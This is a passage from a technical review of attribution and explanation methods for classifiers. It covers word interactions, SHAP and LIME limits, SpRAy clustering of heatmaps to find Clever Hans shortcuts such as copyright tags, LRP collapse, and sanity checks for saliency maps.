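|---|---|---|
| Validity on the original examples | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| Validity on new examples | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| Coverage on new examples | 100% | 82.3% |
| Validity expected by chance on new examples | 71% | 71% |

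Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to context. Context probably explains part of it, but the simpler set did just as well on the original examples and fell behind only on new ones. It has more than 2,000 ranges estimated from 500 examples, so many of its averages must rest on one or two occurrences. More examples would have improved those averages, and we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap would remain. Even so, 84.4% is well above chance, so a word's average weight does carry some information, even in a task that seems designed to make such averages fail.

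### Context or noise?

A word's weight could vary between sentences because the classifier uses context or because the attributions are noisy. Repeating LIME on the same text with new random deletions would reveal some of the noise. One could also ask whether any set of fixed word weights could describe the classifier, even within one text.

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) did this for DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier. They hid random words in each review and tried to predict the score of the remaining text by adding up the weights of the visible words. They then added weights for combinations of words. Their own method, SPEX, searches for the few combinations that matter. The table shows the share of the variation in scores that each explanation predicted. A negative number means the explanation did worse than always guessing the average.

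| Explanation | Reviews of 8–15 words | 32–63 words | 1,024–2,047 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 0.62 | −0.25 | −17.31 |
| LIME weights | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Weights for words and pairs | 0.96 | 0.90 | too slow to compute |
| SPEX | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

In short reviews, the effects of words mostly add up. For the shortest reviews, the word weights that fit best over all versions of the text reached 0.84. No set of word weights could have done much better, so noise in the weights doesn't explain the remaining 16%. Adding pairs of words accounted for most of it.

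SHAP does badly because its values only have to add up to the score of the complete text. For "not great", the SHAP values predict a score of 0 for "great" alone and −1 for "not" alone, but the true scores are 1 and 0. Across the four versions of the text (both words, either word alone, or neither), the SHAP values explain none of the variation in the score. The best-fitting word weights explain half of it, and adding one weight for the pair explains the rest.

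*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found the same limit in reviews of 256 to 512 words. As more versions of a text were collected, the fit with word weights stopped improving, while the fit with word combinations kept improving. Random error should shrink with more data, so this also suggests that context is the cause.

Both experiments use texts with many words missing, and some of the interactions might exist only in such texts. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by tracing what happens inside two larger language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, as they complete sentences like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models first move information about "not" to the position of "amphibian", and their middle layers then build a representation of the whole phrase. In more than 80% of the examples, the output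 of those layers favoured words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas".

However, the models' answers didn't always reflect that representation. Six models, including these two, were right on 92% to 97% of ordinary prompts but only 45% to 58% of negated ones. Later layers often promoted the answer that would be right without the "not". Switching off attention in Llama's later layers, so that they could no longer bring in information from the other words, raised its accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The same word can therefore affect the output partly as part of a phrase and partly as if it stood alone. These models were completing sentences, and a model trained to classify reviews might handle negation differently.

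Some of the variation comes from the attribution methods. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) compared six methods on a classifier that judges how two sentences are related. For three of the methods, about a tenth of the words ranked in the top four were punctuation marks. Nearly every input contained the same two full stops, so the classifier can hardly have used them to tell the classes apart.

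The six methods agreed more about phrases than about words, because they often picked different words from the same phrase. Some of the extra agreement is due to chance, since an average input had 24 words but only 15 phrases. But we would also expect it if the credit for a phrase is clear and the way to divide it among the words is not. In the toy example, "not great" clearly contributes −1, but the choice to give all of it to "not" comes from SHAP's formula.

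### Scoring phrases instead of words

One reply is to report the interaction separately. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, split a word's attribution into its own effect and the influence of every other word on it:

$$\phi_i=\varphi_{i\to i}+\sum_{j\neq i}\varphi_{j\to i}.$$

The own effect, $\varphi_{i\to i}$, is the attribution the word would have if all the others were absent. Applied to SHAP values in the ten toy reviews, the split gives:

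| | SHAP value of "great" | Own effect | Influence of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight plain uses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two uses after "not" | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |

The effect of "great" on its own is now the same in every review, and the influence of "not" is −1 wherever it occurs. An analyst could report both numbers and be right about all ten reviews. But −1 understates the influence of "not", because SHAP gives half of the interaction to each word. "Not" changes the effect of "great" by −2, from 1 to −1.

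It is less clear how well this works on real language models. Baniecki and colleagues applied a version of it to a few prompts for Gemma 3 and checked whether it found pairs of words that people had marked as belonging together. This tests plausibility, and they acknowledge that a rigorous comparison would have to measure faithfulness.

Phrases can also correct a misleading word list. Kang and colleagues report that word-level methods give "fails" a positive weight in "Her acting never fails to impress", so a list built from such weights could present "fails" as praise. SPEX assigns the effect to "never" and "fails" together. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives a similar example from a Llama model used as a sentiment classifier, where "positive" is misleading without the preceding "very little".

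Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on a true-or-false question for GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, which leaves no reason to pull the lever. The model still answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the word "trolley", while SPEX found a joint effect of both uses of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the altered question triggers the model's answer to the original problem. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one prompt. A smaller Llama model was wrong about as often, but the word combinations behind its errors were different.

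The main obstacle to finding interactions is the number of word combinations. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a 500-word review has almost 125,000 pairs. Butler and colleagues found that when a group of words had one of the largest interactions in a text, more than 80% of the smaller groups made by leaving out one word did too. Their method used this pattern to make the search easier and needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX.

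Estimates for larger groups of words are still unreliable. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, fit a set of decision trees to the model's outputs, compute the interactions from the trees, and then correct for what the trees missed. The correction helps with single words, and often with pairs, but it can make estimates for larger groups worse. Each word added to a group beyond two multiplies their bound on the correction's random error by $n$, the number of words in the text. They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. Most reviews are longer than that, so the analyst has to rely on how well the trees imitate the classifier.

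Phrases are also hard to summarise because most are rare. "Great" may occur in hundreds of reviews, but "never fails to impress" in only one. A compromise is to summarise each word but separate its uses by context, much as regional methods split the data for other features. An ExSum rule can do this because it can take the whole sentence into account. In the toy example, one rule for "great" after "not" and another for its other uses would always be right. But someone has to think of the relevant context first, and it may not be next to the word, as in "I can't say this was great".

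*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) explains classifiers by concepts found in their internal activity rather than by words. In one news article, two sport concepts were active, but the pattern "(AFP) AFP", from the name of a news agency, strongly activated a concept linked to world events. To find which words had activated a concept, the researchers still needed word-level attributions, which they describe as noisy.

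Readers may combine words into phrases anyway. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues showed 100 people sentences with each word coloured by its importance and asked them to rate single words. The colours of neighbouring words affected the ratings. When the colours were random, a word like "York" seemed more important if "New" before it had a strong colour, but less important if an unrelated neighbour did. So people can misjudge a word's importance even when the display is accurate.

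### When the direction of a word is stable

A single weight is safer for words that always push the score the same way. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) proves a simple version of this for a form of SHAP that replaces absent words with fixed neutral ones. If a word never gives a lower score than its replacement, whatever the other words are, its attribution can't be negative, because the attribution is an average of the differences between those two scores. In the toy example, "great" fails this condition because "not great" scores lower than "not".

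The theorem does not cover the size of a word's weight. Chen and Guo tested FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, on short statements about a company's results, which it scores from −1 for negative to 1 for positive. In "strong earnings", "strong" got a weight of 0.95 and "earnings" got 0.05. In "stable earnings", the weights were 0.57 and 0.34. The weight of "earnings" rose almost sevenfold, although the two statements had similar scores of 0.94 and 0.87. The difference comes from how the adjectives score without "earnings". The weights imply that "strong financial statement" scores about 0.67 higher than "stable financial statement", so the score depends much more on "earnings" when the adjective is "stable".

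An analyst using the theorem has to check its condition, and intuition may not be enough. Chen and Guo expect "strong" to be positive in every financial context, but the word would presumably count against a company in "a strong decline in sales".

Even the company's name can change a word's weight. In two statements about stable earnings, "earnings" had a weight of 0.36 for Amazon and 0.61 for Coca-Cola. Chen and Guo attribute the difference to investors valuing stability in a mature business and expecting growth from a technology company. That may be true of investors, but the weights only show that FinBERT responds differently to the two names. FinBERT could have learned what investors want, or "Coca-Cola" and "earnings" could simply have appeared together more often in good news in its training data.

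## Do clusters of explanations reveal a classifier's strategies?

Scoring features one at a time loses information when a feature's effect depends on the other features. An analyst can instead group inputs that have similar local explanations, then look at some members of each cluster to work out what they have in common. If a classifier recognises some horses by their shape and others by the fence they are jumping over, the two groups should end up in different clusters.

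Clustering explanations is more important for image classifiers than for most others, because the same pixel can show a sail in one photograph and water in the next. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises ships. The network's heatmaps, which show the attribution of each pixel, highlight the wheelhouse of one ship and the sails or bow of another, but the average heatmap shows only that the middle of the picture matters.

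Clustering also doesn't require the analyst to know what to look for. This helps the analyst find shortcut features, which correlate with the class in the training data but aren't what the classifier is meant to use. Relying on such a feature is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

### How Spectral Relevance Analysis works

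Lapuschkin and his co-authors call their method Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. The analyst applies it to one class at a time:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class, using LRP.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small grid by adding up the attributions in each cell. The grid was 20 by 20, but sizes from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a graph that links each heatmap to the few others most like it.
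4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph.
5. Read the number of clusters from a gap in the eigenvalues, group the heatmaps, and inspect the groups.

The matrix in the fourth step is the graph Laplacian, $L=D-W$. Here $W$ contains the strength $w_{ij}$ of the link between heatmaps $i$ and $j$, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the total strength of each heatmap's links. If we give every heatmap a number $v_i$, then

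$$v^\top Lv=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2.$$

This is zero only if linked heatmaps always have the same number. If the graph has several unconnected pieces, each piece can have its own number, so there is one independent solution per piece. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of completely separate clusters.

Clusters in real data usually have some links between them. Suppose there are four heatmaps in two linked pairs, with links of strength 1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. A weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes them to 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10, and the large gap after the second eigenvalue still indicates two clusters. If the link between the pairs also has strength 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41, and no gap clearly indicates the number of clusters.

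The eigenvectors give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, which an ordinary clustering algorithm can use to group the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues also drew the heatmaps in two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours together but can show clusters that aren't in the data. They write that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies without human interaction. The grouping is automatic, but a person still has to look at each cluster and decide what it means.

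### A horse classifier and a copyright tag

Their best-known example is a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the small-scale patterns in an image as a long list of numbers and scores that list with a linear model. They compared it with a neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. The two found horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

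About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag near the bottom edge. Researchers had already discovered from heatmaps that the Fisher vector classifier relied on this tag, and SpRAy passed the test of finding this known problem. The eigenvalues suggested four clusters: horses with riders; hurdles and other surroundings of horse shows; tags in upright images; and tags in wide images.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then clustered the photographs and the neural network's heatmaps in the same way. Each set formed a single connected cluster. The photographs were arranged by scene and colour, because a tag covers too few pixels to affect their overall similarity.

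The comparison with photographs shows that SpRAy can find something that clustering raw images would miss. It doesn't show that the cluster is more than a subgroup of the data, since the tagged photographs already form one. The comparison with the neural network is more informative because it used the same photographs, so the tag clusters must depend on something other than the data. That could still be the explanation method rather than the classifier, because Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two models.

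Editing the images showed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag to recognise horses. Removing the tag from a horse photograph stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, but hardly changed the neural network's output. The Fisher vector classifier also labelled a picture of a sports car in a meadow as a horse after the tag was pasted onto it.

The car also casts doubt on the idea that the classifier has four strategies. It wasn't in any cluster of horse images, yet the tag had the same effect on it. The classifier may add up evidence in the same way for every image, with the tag counting heavily wherever it appears. If so, the tag clusters show which images contain the tag, and there are two only because the tag appears in different places in upright and wide images. SpRAy found an important feature, but we can't infer the number of strategies from the number of clusters.

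The evidence about hurdles is weaker. Both models found more of the horses in photographs with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier had a cluster of heatmaps that highlighted the hurdles. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. The network may have found more of the horses in these photographs because horses in mid-jump are often photographed from the front, which gives them a tall, narrow outline.

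SpRAy also found a problem that people had missed when inspecting the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes. The developers had padded photographs into squares by repeating the edge pixels. In one cluster of aeroplane images, the heatmaps highlighted this padding at the top and bottom, where it was usually plain blue sky.

Here, the raw photographs also formed clusters, with planes in the sky in one and planes on the ground in another, so comparing with them wouldn't have been enough. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore changed the padding. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, random noise the most and sky blue the least. In photographs without aeroplanes, padding with a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score. This shows that the network uses plain borders as evidence of an aeroplane, although Lapuschkin and colleagues think it relies mainly on the aeroplane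 itself.

### One rule, two clusters

Clusters can suggest several strategies even when the classifier has one rule and the explanations are exact. The card-payment classifier described earlier classifies a payment as genuine if the card and the shop come from the same country. If both countries are equally common, the SHAP values of the card and the shop are ½ and ½ for every genuine payment, so these payments form one cluster.

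Now suppose that 90% of payments take place in A's shops. The attributions for genuine payments become:

| | Card's country | Shop's country |
|---|---|---|
| Card and shop both from A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Card and shop both from B | 0.1 | 0.9 |

There are now two perfectly separate clusters. The second appeared because the data changed, not the classifier, and changing either country still flips the verdict in both groups. An analyst who saw the clusters would probably conclude, wrongly, that the classifier goes by the card's country in one group and the shop's country in the other.

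Clusters of SHAP explanations can reflect groups in the data rather than different strategies, because SHAP compares each input with the rest of the data. For a linear model, each interventional SHAP value is a fixed weight times a feature's difference from its average, so clustering these values is the same as clustering the data after rescaling each feature by its weight. A linear model whose data form five groups can therefore have five explanation clusters, even though it applies the same formula to every input.

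A cluster of explanations might support either of two claims. The first is that the predictions in the group get most of their score from a certain feature, which is what an auditor looking for copyright tags needs to know. The second is that the classifier responds to the same feature differently in different groups. This is closer to what people usually mean by separate strategies, but similar explanations are not enough to establish it.

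### Ranking a thousand classes

Reading eigenvalues by eye is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore extended SpRAy with a score that ranks classes by how suspicious they look. For each class, they divide the heatmaps into clusters in several ways. For each division $C$, they compute a separability $R(C)$, which is high if the clusters' centres are far apart compared with the spread inside the clusters. The class's score is the average over all $m$ divisions:

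$$\tau=\frac1m\sum_{C}R(C).$$

They tested this on handwritten digits with planted shortcuts. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20% of that digit's images, left everything else white, and trained a network. To see whether the network had learned the shortcut, they coloured every image in a validation set. A network that relied on colour would misclassify the other digits as the one coloured in training.

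For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, the two measures agreed. The clusters were well separated, and accuracy on the coloured images fell below 30%. The measures disagreed for 8 and 1. The network trained with coloured 8s often mistook other coloured digits for 8s, but its separability score was close to zero. With coloured 1s, the clusters were well separated, but accuracy stayed above 50%.

This design can distinguish a strategy from a subgroup because it directly measures how colour affects the classifier. The 1s show that this distinction matters in practice. Anders and colleagues kept the heatmaps' colour channels separate, so coloured and white digits may have had different heatmaps even when colour had little effect on the prediction.

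There was no such check for ImageNet. The class "laptop" had the highest score because it contained many almost identical pictures of the same laptop, rendered from the same angle with different patterns on the lid. Most classifiers produce nearly identical heatmaps for nearly identical images, so this cluster could have formed without any special strategy for those pictures. Other clusters looked more like evidence of shortcuts, such as relying on a watermark in pictures of garbage trucks or on the heads of mannequins wearing stoles.

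To test the ranking, Anders and colleagues judged for themselves which classes contained a likely shortcut among the 20 highest-ranked, the 20 lowest-ranked and 63 chosen at random. Among the highest-ranked classes, the score put those with likely shortcuts ahead of the others. Among the random ones, it did little better than chance. They call a high score an excellent indicator of a shortcut, but the result for random classes suggests it is useful only at the very top of the ranking. They also warn that a low score doesn't rule out a shortcut.

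A cluster can also score highly for distinctness without revealing an artefact. When Anders and colleagues clustered attributions from inside the network instead of at the pixels, the two most distinct clusters for "swimming trunks" contained ordinary pictures with no visible artefact. Only the third looked suspicious, because all its pictures showed men's upper bodies.

### Clustering explanations as rankings

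The heatmaps in SpRAy are close together if their values are similar. *Global Attribution Mapping* instead treats each explanation as a ranking of features. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, developed it for data whose features have clear meanings, such as a mushroom's smell or colour. It drops the signs of the attributions and divides them by their total, so that each explanation adds up to 1. It then measures how much two rankings disagree:

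$$d(p,q)=\sum_{i<j}w_iw_j\,\mathbf 1[\,i\text{ and }j\text{ are in opposite orders}\,],\qquad w_i=p_iq_i,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of feature $i$ in the two explanations. A clustering algorithm then picks an actual explanation to represent each group, and the size of the group shows how many predictions it covers.

The distance can be larger between nearly identical explanations than between opposite ones. With two features, if the shares are 51% and 49% in one explanation and 49% and 51% in the other, the distance is about 0.06. If they are 95% and 5% in one and 5% and 95% in the other, it is only about 0.002, so the nearly identical explanations are almost thirty times further apart. An alternative distance that Ibrahim and colleagues recommend for larger datasets has the same problem.

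Dropping the signs also hides opposite effects, as it does in a bar chart. If the countries in the card example are equally common, every payment has shares of ½ and ½, so genuine and suspicious payments form one group.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with two features, A and B. Only A predicted the class in one half of the data, and only B did in the other. A small neural network trained on this data reached 99% accuracy. The method split LIME explanations of 2,000 test cases into groups of 953 and 1,047. The typical explanation gave A 93% of the weight in one group and gave B 95% in the other. When A was the predictive feature in 75% of cases, the corresponding group contained 72% of the cases.

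The groups probably reflect how the classifier works, because it couldn't have been so accurate without using A in one part of the data and B in the other. But both features lie between 0 and 2 in one part and between 3 and 5 in the other, so a plot of the raw data would show two separate squares. The test therefore doesn't show that the method can find strategies when the data don't already fall into groups.

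With only two features, the distance between two explanations is also zero whenever they have the same top feature, so the method does little more than sort them by that feature. On real mushroom data, it divided 1,000 explanations from one attribution method into three groups. On average, eight of the ten most important features were the same in all three. Ibrahim and colleagues point out differences such as whether smell or spore colour ranked first, but these are weak evidence that the network has three ways of recognising a poisonous mushroom.

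### Two known routes to one class

Some researchers, as mentioned earlier, read SHAP clusters as pathways to a prediction. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, built a dataset to see whether such clusters recover pathways that are known in advance. They drew 1,500 points with ten features, each spread evenly between −5 and 5, and assigned three classes at random with probabilities that depended on these scores:

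$$\begin{aligned}
f_1&=4x_1x_2+4x_1+4x_2+\text{other terms},\\
f_2&=4x_1x_2-4x_1-4x_2+\text{other terms},\\
f_3&=0.
\end{aligned}$$

The other terms are random weights times the remaining eight features. Broadly, a point belongs to class 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive, to class 2 if both are negative, and to class 3 if their signs differ. A point can therefore belong to class 3 in two ways, depending on which of the two features is positive.

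A decision tree, a boosted-tree model and a neural network classified 89%, 94% and 96% of test points correctly. A plot of the raw data showed no clusters. The SHAP values of all three models formed the same four main clusters, one each for classes 1 and 2 and two for class 3.

This is a better test than the one with two separate squares, because the points are spread evenly, so gaps in the data can't cause the clusters. SHAP values for a class add up to its score, so we would expect points with very different predictions to separate. The two clusters in class 3 are more informative because their points have similar predictions.

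However, the clusters contain less information about how each model works. The same four clusters appeared in three quite different models because all three had learned roughly the same pattern. The decision tree also had many small clusters, which matched its leaves, the points where its sequences of yes-or-no tests end. The leaves are real parts of how the tree computes its output, but they reflect the kind of model more than anything in the data. An analyst who saw only the neural network's four clusters couldn't tell that the network doesn't use such tests.

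The two routes also may not be two strategies. They could equally be the two ways of satisfying a single condition, that $x_1$ and $x_2$ have different signs. Lin and Fukuyama show that the clusters correspond to different combinations of inputs, which is useful for describing subgroups, but their test doesn't distinguish a model with two separate rules from one with a single rule that covers both.

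### Known shortcuts in small groups

The copyright tag was easier to find because it was in a fifth of the horse images and looked much the same in all of them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried SpRAy under harder conditions. They wanted labels showing which images had a known shortcut feature, because many methods for correcting a classifier need such labels.

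They built eight datasets of 1,000 images each, with a symmetric and an asymmetric version of each of four tasks. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut went with the class in 98% of images, leaving ten exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric versions, one class was split evenly and the other had ten exceptions. Each group of exceptions was 1% of the images, or 2% of its class. A ninth dataset contained microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which the shortcut, the follicle's size, occurred naturally.

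The table shows how well the trained network did on its worst group of test images, and how many of the exceptions SpRAy's labels put in the right group. The counts follow from the group sizes and accuracies that Delzer and Bender report.

| Task and shortcut | Version | Accuracy on the worst group | Exceptions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | Symmetric | 1.8% | 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 |
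| | Asymmetric | 12.0% | 9 of 10 |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | Symmetric | 7.3% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| | Asymmetric | 1.0% | No usable labels |
| Blond hair; gender | Symmetric | 38.2% | No usable labels |
| | Asymmetric | 40.6% | No usable labels |
| Breast cancer cells; hospital's colour cast | Symmetric | 9.2% | 8 of 10 in one class only |
| | Asymmetric | 42.1% | 9 of 10 |
| Follicle's stage; its size | As collected | 48.1% | 70 of 125 and 92 of 114 |

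Delzer and Bender could not use SpRAy's labels for four of the nine datasets, and some of its labels for the other five contained many errors. Of the 30 images of people not smiling that SpRAy put in the exceptional group, only six belonged there. That is ten times the rate expected from picking images at random, but such labels are still a poor basis for correcting a classifier.

SpRAy can fail even when a network relies on the shortcut. The network for the asymmetric smiling task classified only 1% of its worst group correctly, so it clearly relied on the watermark, yet SpRAy produced no usable labels. The network for blond hair relied less on the shortcut, which may partly explain why no cluster showed it.

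Delzer and Bender suggest several other reasons. Gender shows in many small cues, which makes the heatmaps of men or women less alike than those of images with a tag. The watermark was in every photograph and only its opacity varied, so the photographs did not divide sharply into two kinds. Ten exceptions may also be too few and too varied to form a recognisable group.

Small groups can't be the whole explanation, though. In the asymmetric cancer dataset, half the images of healthy tissue came from each of two hospitals. SpRAy's labels were right for only about two thirds of those images, while guessing would have got half right. The colour difference between the hospitals was simple but often faint.

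### Clusters found by people who knew the answer

Even the successful labels took a lot of work. Delzer and Bender tried different network layers, numbers of eigenvectors and ways of preparing the heatmaps. A middle layer gave the best results for the squares, while a layer near the output usually worked best for the other datasets. Sensible-looking heatmaps didn't always give good clusters, and some poor-looking ones did.

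Four standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps as points in two dimensions, looked at many such plots, and marked the clusters by hand. They knew what the shortcut was and could compare their labels with the correct ones. They doubt that someone without this information would have found the same clusters, so the table probably overstates how well SpRAy would do in an ordinary audit.

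Their test also measures something slightly different from finding strategies, because it counts a label as correct if the image has the shortcut feature, whether or not the network used that feature for that image. With the squares, for example, the network trained on the symmetric version judged new images almost entirely by the background and nearly ignored the square. Images with bright and dark backgrounds formed separate clusters, but the network applied the same rule to most of them. It may have treated the exceptions in the training data differently, since it had memorised their correct answers.

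How well the clusters help to correct the network also doesn't show how good the clusters are. For the symmetric squares, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet one correction method reached an average accuracy of 86.8% with SpRAy's labels and 79.6% with the true ones. Delzer and Bender chose the settings using only two validation images from each exceptional group, so large differences could arise by chance.

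Some of the apparent failures may have been discoveries. In the symmetric cancer dataset, SpRAy grouped images that were partly covered by a black bar, all of which happened to show healthy tissue. In the blond-hair datasets, the clusters often followed the background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these as distractions from the shortcuts they had planted, but the networks could have learned to use the bars and backgrounds too. Or the bars may only have made the heatmaps look alike. Removing them and measuring the change in the network's score would show which is true, but Delzer and Bender considered further experiments on these features outside the scope of their study.

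## When do clusters come from the method or the plot instead of the classifier?

Explanations can form clusters because the inputs already form groups, because the attribution method gives similar inputs similar heatmaps regardless of what the classifier has learned, or because the plot exaggerates small differences. All three causes produce groups that look like classifier strategies, but each requires a different check.

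### One rule and two clumps of data

Suppose a classifier's score is $f=x_1+x_2$. Half of the inputs are at (2, 0) and the other half at (0, 2), so both features average 1. Interventional SHAP multiplies each feature's weight by its distance from the average, which gives

$$\phi(2,0)=(2-1,\;0-1)=(1,-1),\qquad \phi(0,2)=(0-1,\;2-1)=(-1,1).$$

The score is 2 for every input, but the explanations form two tight clusters with opposite signs. As with the card payments, the classifier applies the same rule to both groups, and raising either feature by 1 raises the score by 1.

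With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the explanations are $(w_1,-w_2)$ and $(-w_1,w_2)$, so they form two clusters whatever the classifier has learned, unless both weights are zero. If the inputs were spread evenly along the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2), the explanations would be spread evenly too, and the clusters would disappear without any change to the classifier.

They do depend on the attribution method:

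| Method | Explanation at (2, 0) | Explanation at (0, 2) | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| Gradient × input | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Conditional SHAP | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes with each feature, so it shows directly that both groups follow the same rule. Conditional SHAP also gives one cluster, but it is less helpful because it assigns zero to both features even though the classifier uses both. This happens because every input has the same score, so learning a feature's value never changes the expected score.

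### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the later layers

For images, the attribution method can be a bigger problem than the data. LRP has several rules for passing the score back through a network, and a popular one, the $z^+$ rule, passes it only along positive contributions. If neuron $i$ has activation $h_i$ and feeds neuron $j$ through the weight $w_{ij}$, its share of the relevance of $j$ is

$$\frac{[w_{ij}h_i]^+}{\sum_k[w_{kj}h_k]^+},$$

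where $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The shares for one layer form a matrix without negative entries, and the heatmap comes from multiplying these matrices together. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A matrix of rank 1 turns every starting point into the same pattern, apart from its overall size and sign.

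A network with two neurons per layer shows why. Suppose that in every layer, the first neuron passes 80% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 20% to the second, while the second neuron passes 60% to the first neuron below and 40% to the second. The analyst puts all the relevance on the first neuron in the top layer to explain "cat", and on the second to explain "dog".

| Layers passed | Explanation of "cat" | Explanation of "dog" |
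|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| 1 | 80% / 20% | 60% / 40% |
| 2 | 76% / 24% | 72% / 28% |
| 3 | 75.2% / 24.8% | 74.4% / 25.6% |

Each step takes a weighted average of the same two splits, 80/20 and 60/40, so the difference between the explanations shrinks to a fifth of its previous size. Negative shares can prevent this because the result no longer has to lie between the two splits.

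In a real network, the shares depend on the image and on the weights of the early layers, so different images still get different heatmaps. But the heatmaps lose information about the later layers, which decide the class. Clustering these heatmaps may therefore group images by the edges and textures that the early layers detect, even if the classifier as a whole treats those images the same way.

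Sixt and his co-authors tested this on 200 images with two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For one photograph, the $z^+$ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Across the images, the affected methods gave nearly the same heatmap for the correct class as for a random one, with a structural similarity close to 1. For the other methods it was between 0.4 and 0.8. The LRP variants differed:

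| LRP variant | What happened |
|---|---|
| α1β0 (the $z^+$ rule) | Collapsed to one pattern, as the theorem predicts |
| α2β1, which also counts some negative contributions | Collapsed in the tests |
| α5β4, which counts more of them | Collapsed less on VGG-16, but considerably on ResNet-50 |
| Composite, with LRP-z in the final dense layers and an αβ rule below | Later layers changed the brightness of regions but not the details within them; no real improvement on ResNet-50 |
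| LRP-z, which keeps all signs | Did not collapse |

DeepLIFT, a related method that compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input, didn't collapse either. It lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and when the researchers removed that feature, DeepLIFT collapsed too. LIME and KernelSHAP avoid the problem because they only run the classifier on altered inputs.

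Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the fault because standard test images contain only one kind of object and it is easy to blame the network for a strange heatmap. They also think the fault may be harmless where simple local features are enough to determine the answer, as in brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. A heatmap from an affected rule can still highlight something the classifier uses. The copyright tag that SpRAy found is convincing because editing the images changed the predictions, a test that doesn't depend on the LRP rule.

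### Explaining a network with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed testing for such faults by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and checking whether the heatmaps change. The test can randomise one layer at a time, or start at the output and work down. If the heatmaps stay the same, they can't be explaining what the network learned. An edge detector would fail the test because its output depends only on the image.

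Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back, failed. Sixt and his co-authors found that most LRP variants fail too. They also found a bug in the original code that made guided backpropagation look even less sensitive to the early layers than it is.

Methods that avoid the collapse can still copy the image into the heatmap. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) randomised one layer of VGG-19 at a time and found that gradient × input showed the outline of a bird whichever layer was randomised. This method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, so part of the image remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless. LRP-z is equivalent to gradient × input in many common networks, so clusters of LRP-z heatmaps may also partly reflect the images.

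The weights can still affect these methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that DeepLIFT and all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified are sensitive to randomisation. A heatmap's values can change a lot while a person can still recognise the bird in it.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one may rightly get similar heatmaps. They built tasks without this problem, such as classifying images that pair an espresso with a baboon, where only the espresso determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both halves for a random one, so it passed the sanity check.

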